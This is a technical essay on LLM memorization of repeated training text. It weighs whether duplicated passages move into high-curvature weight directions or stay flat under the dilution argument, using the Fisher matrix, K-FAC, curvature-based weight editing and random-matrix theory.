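# Repeated training text and the curvature-dilution account of memorization

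## Loss curvature, memorized text and the dilution argument

Large language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, which researchers call memorization. Memorization raises copyright and privacy problems and makes it harder to tell whether a model has worked something out or copied it. A recent method looks for memorized text inside a model by measuring loss curvature. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and training lowers it by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Loss curvature is how fast the loss rises, to second order, when the weights move in a given direction.

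In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that memorized text depends on weight directions along which the loss, averaged over a large sample of text, hardly curves. Their explanation, the dilution argument, is that each memorized passage uses its own direction, and one passage has almost no effect on an average over millions.

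Repeated text poses a problem for this explanation. A passage that occurs ten thousand times in the training data also counts ten thousand times in the average, so the loss ought to look curved along its direction. Yet models memorize repeated passages most. In its simplest form, the dilution argument implies that the best-memorized text should be the least likely to lie in the low-curvature directions where Merullo and colleagues found memorized text. No published study appears to have tested this directly by varying the number of copies of a passage and measuring how its directions rank by curvature.

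### Verbatim memorization and the number of copies

The usual test for verbatim memorization comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The test splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a continuation. The model receives the prefix and decodes greedily, taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. If the output matches the true continuation exactly, the continuation counts as extractable. Carlini and colleagues required 50 correct tokens, while work on the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data, often requires 32 after a 32-token prefix.

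The test fails a passage if the model gets one token wrong, even when it reproduces the rest perfectly. For this reason, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, instead count the token edits that separate the output from the original. The test also passes text that any decent model could continue without having memorized it, such as a run of consecutive numbers. To estimate how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on other data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%, so most of the completions that pass the test are real memorization.

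*FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition on extractable text the "most widely corroborated result" in the field. For the standard measurement, Carlini and colleagues took sequences from the Pile, an 825 GB public corpus, and sorted them into buckets of 1,000 by how often they occur, from 2 to 900 times. They then prompted the GPT-Neo models, which had trained on the Pile. The extractable fraction rose log-linearly, meaning that each time the copy count grew by a fixed factor, the fraction rose by about the same amount. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models generate text without prompts and found a much steeper effect. The models produced a sequence present 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence present once.

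These observations are of text found on the web, where the text that people copy differs in other ways from the rest. Software licences and liturgy, for example, are formulaic as well as common. To separate the effect of repetition from that of formulaic wording, researchers have to insert the copies themselves. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with book passages, biographies and test questions, which they randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times in corpora of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization rose with the number of copies in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights). At the same copy count, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion.

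If a sequence appears *m* times in a dataset of *N* examples, its memorization in these experiments tracks *m*/*N* more closely than *m* alone. This ratio is also the sequence's weight in any average over the dataset. A higher *m*/*N*, which makes a text easier to extract, should therefore also increase the loss curvature along that text's directions.

Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. Under ordinary left-to-right training, extraction grew logarithmically with repetition and then leveled off. When the repeated copies were each split at different points into a beginning, a middle and an end, and then rearranged, extraction started lower and grew about linearly.

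A high copy count is a strong cause of memorization under ordinary training, but it does not guarantee memorization in general. Wei and colleagues found that a model exposed to the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training no longer had them memorized at the end. The training objective can matter even more. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model under standard training reproduced most test sequences almost perfectly after 128 exposures, scoring above 0.95 on Rouge-L, an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. Models trained with the Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of tokens out of the training signal, stayed below 0.4. *Apertus* (2025) reports that 8- and 70-billion-parameter models trained with the same loss stayed at about 0.18, the score for unrelated books, at every exposure count up to 128.

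Nor does all memorized text have many copies. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the sequences memorized by the Pythia models into three groups:

- recitation, for sequences with at least 6 duplicates in the corpus;
- reconstruction, for predictable patterns such as counting;
- recollection, for everything else, which is mostly rare text.

Recitation accounted for most memorized sequences at every model size. Recollection's share grew fastest with size, from 4.49% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Duan and colleagues likewise found that repeated sequences make up most memorized content, but that the model also retained many sequences through later training that had appeared only once.

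It is somewhat unclear how many of those are truly one-off. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 94% of the sequences memorized by a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model occur at least once in every 5 million examples, and it questions whether a single exposure is ever enough. Partial copies also complicate the count. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) finds that in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to new data, memorized sequences share many more eight-token fragments with the rest of the data than comparable unmemorized sequences do. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-duplicates and paraphrased templates survive even aggressive deduplication.

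Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied how training on other data affects memorized text, which may explain why some texts need more copies than others. They simulated updates at saved checkpoints of the Pythia models and measured whether each update pointed with or against the gradient of a given memorized sequence. For sequences with more than five occurrences, updates from other data pointed against the memorized solution through most of training, so the copies repaired the damage. For rare memorized sequences, those updates were close to perpendicular on average and did little harm. The sample was small, with 32 sequences of each kind per model, but the result suggests that memorized text is not all stored in the same way. The rare sequences look like the isolated directions of the dilution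 argument, while the repeated ones look less isolated.

### Sharp for one example, flat in the average

Write θ for the full list of weights and *L*(θ) for the loss. A small step of size ε along a direction *u* changes the loss by approximately

*L*(θ + ε*u*) − *L*(θ) ≈ ε ∇*L*·*u* + ½ ε² *u*ᵀ*Hu*

The first term is the slope. In the second, *H* is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, and *u*ᵀ*Hu* is the curvature along *u*. Moving along a direction means changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. The eigenvectors of *H* are mutually perpendicular directions, and the curvature along each is its eigenvalue. Sorting these directions from highest to lowest eigenvalue gives the curvature spectrum.

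A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it. Most work in this area uses the Fisher matrix instead. For one example *x*ᵢ it is

*F*ᵢ = E[ ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*ᵢ) ∇log *p*(*y*|*x*ᵢ)ᵀ ]

where the label *y* (for a language model, the next token) comes from the model's own predicted probabilities. For models that output probabilities through a softmax function, as language models do, this equals the Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian, which keeps the curvature due to outputs responding to weights and drops a remainder. It has a convenient reading. The number *u*ᵀ*F*ᵢ*u*, the per-example curvature, is the average squared slope of the log-probability along *u*. If a step along *u* leaves the predictions on example *i* alone, it is zero. If the step upsets them, it is large.

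The Fisher matrix of a dataset is the average of the per-example Fisher matrices, *F* = (1/*N*) Σ *F*ᵢ, so the aggregate curvature along any direction is the average of the per-example curvatures along it. The dilution argument follows from this and an assumption about how networks store information.

Suppose a dataset holds a million passages. Direction *u* affects the loss on only one, a memorized passage, where its curvature is 1,000. Direction *w* encodes something used in every passage, such as a piece of grammar, and has a curvature of 1 on each. On the memorized passage, *u* is a thousand times sharper than *w*. Averaged over the dataset, *u*'s curvature drops to 0.001 while *w*'s stays at 1, so *w* becomes the sharper direction. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the authors' company, Goodfire, describes a flat direction as one where moving the weights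 changes the loss on very few examples.

Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples "point in different directions and largely cancel in the average", while mechanisms that many inputs share "add coherently". "Cancel" is a little loose, because Fisher contributions are never negative and so can't cancel. The average instead divides a contribution that only one example makes by the number of examples. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) are more exact in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They describe the directions for particular samples as largely perpendicular, with the average suppressing each by a factor of about 1/|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the dataset.

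Repeating a memorized passage raises the aggregate curvature along its direction, *u*. If the passage occurs *m* times among *N* training examples, that curvature is *mc*/*N*, where *c* is the per-example curvature. With *c* = 1,000 and a million examples, a thousand copies give *u* an aggregate curvature of 1, the same as the grammar direction *w*. This assumes that *c* stays constant as the copies accumulate, but it may fall, because an example's curvature decreases as the model becomes certain of the right answer.

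The dilution argument assumes that the loss on each memorized example curves sharply along directions of its own. For the sharpness, Merullo and colleagues rely on earlier work, including *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, where Garg, Ravikumar and Roy proposed per-example curvature as a measure of memorization and checked it against independent memorization scores for images. Garg and colleagues measured how the loss curves when the input image changes, with the weights held fixed, whereas the dilution argument concerns curvature in the weights. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote and consider it unimportant for their point, but it makes the support only suggestive.

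Bernstein and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether curvature separates memorization from generalization, using networks small enough to compute an exact Fisher matrix for each layer. They trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. They then kept the highest-curvature directions of one layer and deleted the rest. In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for near-maximum accuracy on the photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image recovered together as directions were restored.

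The same experiments give a way of counting how many examples a direction serves. If *c*ᵢ is the curvature that example *i* contributes along a direction, its participation ratio is

Ψ = (Σ *c*ᵢ)² / (*n* Σ *c*ᵢ²)

This ratio equals 1 when all *n* examples contribute equally and 1/*n* when only one contributes. In the first layer, it fell by roughly a factor of ten from the top of the spectrum to the bottom, with photographs dominating the top and noise images the bottom. Dilution predicts this order, but one would expect a larger drop if each memorized image had its own direction, because the ratio at the bottom would then approach 1/*n*, with *n* in the thousands.

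In a second experiment with a similar result, Bernstein and colleagues took the Fisher matrix of a single noise image and deleted its nine sharpest directions from the network. Accuracy on the training photographs stayed at 100%, but accuracy on the noise images as a group fell from 100% to 75.6%, so the noise images evidently share directions with one another. In a network that had memorized wrong labels on real photographs, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in constant proportion along the whole first-layer spectrum. Memorized and general content are therefore separated in some layers and for some kinds of content, but the idea that each example has its own private direction is an idealization even in a small network.

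### K-FAC and the curvature edit

An exact Fisher matrix is out of reach for a language model with billions of weights. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method that James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. It works on one weight matrix *W* at a time. Let *a* be the activations that enter *W* at some position in the text, and *g* the gradient of the loss on its output side. K-FAC summarizes these in two much smaller matrices,

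*A* = E[*aa*ᵀ] and *G* = E[*gg*ᵀ]

and approximates the Fisher matrix of *W* by their Kronecker product, *G* ⊗ *A*. Each eigenvector of this product pairs one eigenvector *u* of *G* with one eigenvector *v* of *A*, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. A pair amounts to a simple component of the weight matrix that reads the input pattern *v* and writes the output pattern *u*.

*AI Engram* (2026) states K-FAC's two assumptions, that layers do not interact and that activations within a layer are independent of the gradients. The second assumption matters for rare text. If only a share *s* of positions in the data activates the input pattern *v*, and the output pattern *u* receives gradient at exactly those positions, the exact curvature of the pair is proportional to *s*. K-FAC averages the activation and gradient statistics separately and then multiplies them, which gives *s*². For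 a passage with *m* copies among *N* examples, curvature is therefore diluted by a factor of *m*/*N* in the exact Fisher matrix and (*m*/*N*)² in K-FAC. This derivation covers an idealized case, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. If it holds even roughly in real models, K-FAC makes rare text look flatter than it is, and a passage needs many more copies to rank high in the K-FAC spectrum than in the true one.

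The curvature edit uses this spectrum to decide which parts of a weight matrix to delete:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text from the model's training mix through the model. At each chosen matrix *W*, record the activations *a* and the gradients *g*, using next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions.
2. Average the records into *A* and *G*. Find the eigenvectors *v*ⱼ of *A*, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors *u*ᵢ of *G*, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
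3. Rewrite *W* in terms of the pairs. The coefficient *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ is the amount of *W* that lies along pair (*i*, *j*).
4. Give each pair a curvature mass of λᵢμⱼ. Starting from the largest, keep pairs until they add up to a chosen fraction of the total mass.
5. Set every other coefficient to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They edited the gate and up projections, two of the three matrices in the feed-forward block, in layers 23, 24 and 25. They kept 60% of the curvature mass, which can be much less than 60% of the pairs because a few very curved pairs can hold much of the mass. The edit requires no list of texts to forget, but the researchers chose the layers through a search that used known memorized sequences.

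The edit reduced exact recitation of memorized training text from 99.9% of sequences to 3.4%. The share of outputs matching the original on at least three quarters of their tokens fell from 100% to 8.8%. The rate for a separate set of famous quotations remained higher, at 16.1%. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose from 19.04 to 22.84 on ordinary text, so the edit does some general damage. Scores on logical reasoning tests stayed between 95% and 106% of their original level.

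Merullo and colleagues also reduced recitation to 3.0%, at a slightly lower perplexity of 22.49, by discarding the smallest singular values of the matrices in layer 21. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its various directions and involve no curvature data. The large drop from the curvature edit therefore does not establish that curvature is the right way to sort the weights. The researchers suggest that large singular values may happen to line up with high curvature, but they did not test this directly.

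The activation measurements are better evidence for the spectrum itself. At the input to the feed-forward block of layer 22, the bottom half of the curvature directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text. The top tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text, and the bands in between ranked in order of curvature. Sorting the directions by singular value produced no such gradient.

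How far these results apply to repeated text depends on what was in the test set. Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 memorized sequences, each with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token continuation, and used half for tuning and half for testing. They removed near-identical sequences so that boilerplate would not inflate the results, but a software licence that appears once in the test set may still occur thousands of times in the training corpus. Their description of the set does not include the number of copies of each sequence in the corpus. The 3.4% is therefore an average over an unknown mixture of common and rare text. If OLMo-2 resembles the Pythia models, in which most memorized sequences are repeated ones, a good part of that mixture had many copies.

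## The case that repetition moves text into high-curvature directions

Aggregate curvature is an average over examples, so it depends only on how many examples respond to a step along a direction and how strongly they respond. Suppose 5,000 sentences in a dataset rely on the same rule of grammar, and we replace them with 5,000 copies of one paragraph that relies just as heavily on its own direction. The paragraph's direction gains exactly the curvature that the rule's direction loses. Merullo and colleagues attribute high aggregate curvature to mechanisms "used by many inputs", and each copy of the paragraph is an input. By that reasoning, a text with enough copies should end up near the top of the curvature spectrum, among the general mechanisms.

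Counting the examples that contribute to a direction's curvature also fails to distinguish copies of one text from unrelated examples. If *m* copies among *N* examples each contribute curvature *h* along a direction and the other examples contribute none, the participation ratio that Bernstein and colleagues use is (*mh*)²/(*N* × *mh*²), or *m*/*N*. The ratio is the same if *m* unrelated examples contribute equally. Distinguishing the two cases would require removing the duplicates from the data before measuring.

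### The prediction for exact copies

As shown earlier, *m* copies of a passage among *N* examples give the passage's own direction *u* an aggregate curvature of *mh*/*N*, where *h* is the curvature that each copy contributes. In a dataset of 1,000,000 examples, a single copy of a passage with *h* = 50 gives *u* an aggregate curvature of 0.00005. A shared direction with a curvature of 1 on 20% of the examples and 0 on the rest has an aggregate curvature of 0.2. A hundred copies of the passage raise the curvature of *u* to 0.005, which is still only one-fortieth of the shared direction's. At 4,000 copies the two are equal, and with more copies *u* has the higher curvature.

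The passage matches the shared direction when its copies make up 0.2/50, or 0.4%, of the dataset, so a dataset a thousand times larger would need 4 million copies. Few texts come close to that share. The most repeated insertions in the Hubble experiments appeared 256 times in 100 billion tokens. If such a passage is 100 tokens long, its copies make up about one part in four million of the corpus, and its *h* would have to be nearly 800,000 to match the shared direction.

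Under K-FAC, which squares the share in the idealized case, the passage needs even more copies to match the shared direction. The passage's score is then 50 × (*m*/*N*)² and the shared direction's is 0.2², or 0.04, so the two are equal at about 28,000 copies instead of 4,000.

These numbers reduce the conflict between the dilution argument and the fact that models memorize repeated text best. A few hundred copies multiply a passage's curvature by a few hundred, but the starting value is tiny, so the passage can be easy to extract and still rank low. Only text repeated as often as licence headers and cookie notices would have much chance of reaching the top. This also makes it hard to refute the view that repetition moves text into high-curvature directions, because finding a moderately repeated passage in a low-curvature direction would not count against it.

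### Frequency and curvature in simple models

In a linear bigram model trained with squared loss, curvature is exactly proportional to token frequency. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone, and in this linear version the weights form a table with one row for each possible current token. Kunstner and Bach (2025) proved in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* that the eigenvalues of the model's Hessian are the token frequencies. The curvature along any weight in a token's row equals that token's share of the data.

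The proportionality is exact for two reasons. First, each token has its own row, so no other token adds curvature there. Second, the second derivative of squared error doesn't depend on how well the model fits, so a well-learned token keeps its full curvature. Language models have neither property, because they share weights between tokens and train with cross-entropy loss, whose second derivative does depend on the fit.

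Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, came a step closer to language models with a linear softmax classifier under cross-entropy loss. In a language model, each class would be a possible next token. Once the classifier has learned to assign examples to the right classes, the Hessian for the weights of class *k* is approximately

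*p*(1 − *p*) × π*ₖ* × *H̄ₖ*

Here π*ₖ* is the class's share of the data, *H̄ₖ* depends on the inputs in that class, and *p* is the probability the model gives the right answer. The share multiplies the curvature, as it does in *mh*/*N*. The saturation effect comes from the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as *p* approaches 1.

Curvature comes to depend on class frequency only during training. At the start, the model gives all classes equal probability, so every example contributes equally to the curvature for every class, and common and rare classes have the same curvature. As the model learns to classify the examples, the curvature for each class's weights comes mainly from that class's own examples. Kunstner and colleagues saw curvature come to correlate with frequency during training with Adam, a standard optimizer, and found a similar pattern in the last layer of deep networks. They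 also note that this is not a general law, since some weight settings produce the opposite pattern.

Their linear experiment resembles memorization because the inputs were random numbers unrelated to the labels, so the model had no rule to learn and could only fit individual examples. Frequency still affected curvature. However, the examples in a class shared a label but had different inputs, whereas copies of a passage are identical throughout. Extending the result from frequent labels in an output layer to frequent passages in the middle of a language model is plausible, but an extrapolation.

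### Copies and epochs

A text can appear more often in training because the dataset contains more copies of it or because training runs for more epochs (complete passes through the dataset). Both increase the model's exposure to the text, but only extra copies increase the text's share of the training data. In a dataset of *N* passages, a passage with one copy appears *E* times among *EN* presentations after *E* epochs, so its share is still 1/*N*. A passage with 300 copies in a single epoch gets the same number of exposures as a passage with one copy over 300 epochs, but it has 300 times the weight in the average.

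The vision experiment by Merullo and colleagues shows that many epochs can produce memorization on their own. They gave random labels to 10% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters on the dataset for 300 epochs. After training, the model produced the wrong label it had learned for 81.6% of the mislabelled images.

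The researchers then applied the curvature edit to the feed-forward blocks of the first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass. The edited model gave the memorized label for only 3.5% of the mislabelled images and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on unseen images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Three hundred exposures had evidently not moved the memorized labels into the high-curvature part of the weights, as the dilution argument predicts. The researchers measured curvature on 10,000 training images, less than 1% of the ImageNet training set, so most of the mislabelled images did not contribute to the average.

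As with text, discarding small singular values removed just as much memorization, but it recovered fewer true labels (58.9%). The activations are again more specific evidence, because in the last layer the top tenth of the curvature directions responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to memorized ones, and the singular-value ordering showed no such pattern.

Bernstein and colleagues trained their networks for 200 epochs, and their noise images also stayed mainly at the bottom of the first-layer spectrum. The mislabelled photographs did not, so a small share does not always put an example at the bottom. Training for many epochs did not push memorized examples to the top in either study.

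None of these experiments gave some images more copies than others, so they support the claim that epochs do not change the share, but they do not test whether copies raise curvature. A cleaner test would show two models the same passages equally often, with one model seeing copies within a single epoch and the other seeing the passages over repeated epochs. Both models should become about equally certain of the passages, so saturation should affect them about equally. If the share matters as *mh*/*N* implies, the passages should have much higher aggregate curvature in the model that saw copies.

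### When a repeated text stands out from the background

Most directions in a large model have little curvature, including those for passages with few copies. The eigenvectors there mix many examples' directions, so none corresponds to a single passage. With enough copies, a passage gets its own eigenvector, and this may happen long before its curvature is comparable to that of a shared mechanism.

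Bernstein and colleagues examine a related question in what they call the barcode model. Each training example has *r* features that predict its label and a barcode of *d* random numbers that identifies the example but is unrelated to its label. They flip some of the labels at random and fit a linear model. The fit uses chance correlations between barcodes and flipped labels, which is a simple form of memorization. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards improves predictions of the clean labels by an amount proportional to *d*/(*n* − *r* − *d* − 1), where *n* is the number of training examples.

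In a real network nobody knows in advance which weights are the barcode, so the edit has to rely on curvature. In a linear model with squared loss, the curvature along a direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it. The barcodes have a variance of 1 in every direction, but in a finite sample the random numbers line up by chance along some directions more than others. An informative feature therefore needs a variance clearly above 1 to stand out, and the threshold is

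1 + √(*d*/(*n* − *r*))

Below it, the feature's eigenvector merges with those of the barcodes, and deleting low-curvature directions removes useful information along with the memorized noise.

This threshold comes from random-matrix theory. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved it for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Baik and Silverstein (2004) extended it to real and non-Gaussian data, and to any ratio of dimensions to samples, in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, the threshold was 1.71 and the predicted upper edge of the background was 2.91. Directions with true variances of 3 and 4 produced eigenvalues of 3.78 and 4.59, close to the predicted 3.75 and 4.67.

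The barcode threshold concerns a feature that all examples have, and the model contains no duplicates. The same theory yields a threshold for one example with many copies. The derivation below starts from published theorems, and nobody appears to have tested the result on a language model.

1. Give each of *n* background examples a vector of *d* independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The curvature along a direction is the average squared component of these vectors. Its eigenvalues lie between (1 − √*c*)² and (1 + √*c*)², where *c* = *d*/*n*. With *n* = 10,000 and *d* = 400, *c* is 0.04 and the eigenvalues run from 0.64 to 1.44.
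2. Add *m* copies of one more vector of the same kind. Its squared length is about *d*, so the copies add a curvature of *md*/*n*, or *mc*, along its direction.
3. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, proved that one added direction produces a separate eigenvalue only if its strength exceeds a critical value set by the background. For this background, their formula gives √*c* + *c*.
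4. The copies therefore stand out when *mc* > √*c* + *c*, which simplifies to *m* > 1 + √(*n*/*d*).

With 10,000 background vectors in 400 dimensions, the threshold is 6 copies. Baik and Silverstein's theorem gives the same threshold if samples and dimensions are swapped, with the repeated text as one item of weight *m* among *n* items of weight 1. They also remark that, for Gaussian data, eigenvalues well separated from the rest show that the samples are not independent draws from one distribution. Duplicates are one source of dependence, but a feature common to many examples can also produce a separate eigenvalue.

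The theorems also show how closely the new eigenvector matches the text's own direction. The squared overlap, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, is

1 − (*n*/*d*)/(*m* − 1)²

In the example, it is 0 at 6 copies, 0.75 at 11 and 0.94 at 21, so about fifteen more copies take a text from undetectable to nearly isolated.

The text's rank among the shared directions changes much more slowly. At 11 copies, its eigenvalue is about 1.54, barely above the background's upper edge of 1.44. Matching a shared direction with 100 times the average background curvature would take about 2,475 copies. The gap widens as the dataset grows, because the number of copies needed to stand out from the background rises with the square root of *n*, while the number needed to match a shared direction rises in proportion to *n*. With a million background vectors, the text stands out after 51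 copies but needs nearly 250,000 to match the shared direction.

Sharper texts need fewer copies to stand out. If the text's vector has κ times the typical squared length, the condition becomes *m*κ > 1 + √(*n*/*d*), so in the smaller example a text with κ above 6 stands out with a single copy. Memorized passages are supposed to be unusually sharp, so some might stand out without any repetition.

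Unlike in this model, gradients in real networks are correlated and the background is stronger in some directions than others, which could move the threshold considerably. A few strong shared directions are less of a problem, because Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that their result still holds when the background has some eigenvalues separate from the rest. But the result requires the text's direction to be random relative to the background, which is doubtful for ordinary prose.

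The closest experiment on copy counts comes from image generation. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, on CIFAR-10 with some images repeated between 2 and 800 times. They passed each image through the model repeatedly at a fixed noise setting and recorded the highest setting at which the model still returned it. The median was 0.142 for images with one copy, compared with 0.137 for images outside the training set. For images with 8 or more copies, the medians were between 1.04 and 1.43. In a model trained without the duplicates, the same images scored between 0.12 and 0.27, so the copies caused the difference.

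Beyond 8 copies, increasing the number of copies a hundredfold raised the score by a factor of only 1.38. López Amado and colleagues show that, for an ideal model, the score depends only logarithmically on the image's share, *m*/*N*. Distinctive images needed fewer copies to stand out. In a smaller training set, the score distinguished added CIFAR-10 photographs from 8 copies on, but coloured handwritten digits from a single copy. The early jump and the advantage of unusual images both resemble the threshold for standing out. But the experiment measured the stability of images under the model, not curvature in its weights, so the resemblance is only an analogy and is not evidence about whether curvature grows in proportion to *m*.

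### Two assumptions

The prediction *mh*/*N* depends on the assumption that saturation does not lower *h* as copies accumulate. If *h* fell in proportion to 1/*m*, the drop would offset the added copies and the aggregate curvature would not rise.

The prediction also depends on the passage having a direction of its own. If other texts depend on the same direction, they add to its curvature, and the passage may rank high for reasons unrelated to its copies. Near-duplicates make copies harder to count, since they may use some of the passage's directions and not others. Common facts also complicate matters, because thousands of documents may state the same fact in different words without any of them being a copy.

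## The case that well-learned text adds little curvature however often it is repeated

Language models train with cross-entropy loss, under which *h*, the curvature that each copy of a passage contributes, shrinks as the model becomes certain of the text. Repeating a passage adds more copies to the total, but it also makes the model more certain, so each copy contributes less. In a simple model of one repeated example, these two effects nearly cancel once the model has learned the example. With a hundred times as many copies, each then contributes about a hundredth as much, and the total curvature hardly changes.

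### Certainty and curvature

Cross-entropy loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right next token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and let *z* be the model's score for the right one minus its score for the wrong one, so that *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The second derivative of the loss with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*). It equals 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.0099 when *p* is 0.99, and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999.

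The Fisher matrix gives the same value. A label drawn from the model's own predictions is the right token with probability *p*, and the slope of the loss then has size 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it is the wrong token, and the slope has size *p*. The average squared slope is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*).

The loss's curvature along a weight direction is its curvature in the score multiplied by the squared slope of the score along that direction. Per-example curvature is therefore the product of two factors, how strongly the weights move the score and how uncertain the model is. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the version for many outcomes, where the uncertainty factor becomes the matrix diag(**p**) − **pp**ᵀ. Every entry of this matrix goes to zero as one probability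 approaches 1. *DLCFT* (2022) also derives this limit.

Cohen and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using the whole set at every step. Under cross-entropy, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose for most of training and dropped at the end. Under squared error, the same network showed no late drop. For ten of the photographs, *p*(1 − *p*) fell steadily near the end of training, but the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built only from the slopes of the scores kept rising. The drop therefore came from the network's growing certainty rather than from the weights losing influence on the output. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) reports a similar late drop for networks trained on small batches, which is closer to how language models train.

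These networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, so most examples saturated together. A language model never saturates this way on ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues measured a perplexity of 19.04 for OLMo-2 7B, which means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1/19, as a geometric mean. Directions used for ordinary text should therefore keep much of their curvature, while a direction used for one memorized passage can lose nearly all of it. Saturation can thus change how directions rank by curvature even if the top eigenvalues never fall.

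A model is also more certain of some tokens in a memorized passage than others. If a passage has 100 tokens with equally steep scores, and the model predicts 95 of them with a probability of 0.999 and 5 with a probability of 0.7, the five uncertain tokens supply about 92% of the passage's curvature. The saturation claim applies mainly to the inside of a passage, because some tokens stay uncertain after any number of copies. The first few words of a software licence remain hard to predict because the preceding text usually gives no sign that a licence is about to start. Tokens also remain hard to predict where copies continue differently.

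### A toy derivation for one repeated example

The derivation below uses a toy model that gives one example a weight of its own and ignores everything else in the network. No published experiment appears to have checked the derivation on a language model.

1. Let the example's score equal its weight, *z* = *w*, and start at *w* = 0, where *p* is 1/2. The example makes up a share *s* = *m*/*N* of the data.
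2. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, the weight grows at the speed *s*(1 − *p*), or *s*/(1 + eʷ).
3. Solving this equation gives *w* + eʷ = 1 + *st*, where *t* is training time, the learning rate times the number of steps.
4. The aggregate curvature along the weight is *sp*(1 − *p*). Before the model has learned the example, this is about *s*/4 and so proportional to *m*.
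5. Once the model has learned it, 1 − *p* is about 1/(*st*). The aggregate curvature is then about *s* × 1/(*st*), or 1/*t*, and the share has dropped out.

The table compares examples with different shares after the same training time. The last column shows what the curvature would be if *h* stayed at its starting value of 1/4.

| *st* | Probability of the right token | Aggregate curvature | Aggregate curvature with *h* fixed |
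|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.27/*t* | 0.29/*t* |
| 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.53/*t* | 0.68/*t* |
| 8.4 | 0.88 | 0.88/*t* | 2.1/*t* |
| 22 | 0.95 | 1.00/*t* | 5.5/*t* |
| 152 | 0.993 | 1.01/*t* | 38/*t* |

Going from 2.7 to 152 takes about 56 times as many copies, but the curvature less than doubles. The first few copies still matter, because a half-learned text gains curvature almost as fast as *mh*/*N* predicts.

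A steeper score adds little curvature in the end either. If the score is *aw* instead of *w*, each copy has *a*² times the curvature at a given level of certainty, but the model also learns the text *a*² times as fast, and the aggregate curvature again ends up near 1/*t*. This is because the aggregate curvature along the example's own direction always equals *p* times the speed at which its score rises. The score of a learned text grows roughly as the logarithm of *st*, so its speed is about 1/*t* whatever the values of *s* and *a*.

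The slopes that Cohen and colleagues measured kept growing during training, whereas *a* is constant here. Moderate growth does not change the result. For example, if the score is the product of two equal weights, its squared slope grows in proportion to the score, and the curvature still tends to 1/*t*. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) argues that in feed-forward networks generally, the slopes grow like a polynomial in the weights while the uncertainty shrinks exponentially, so their product falls as the loss approaches zero.

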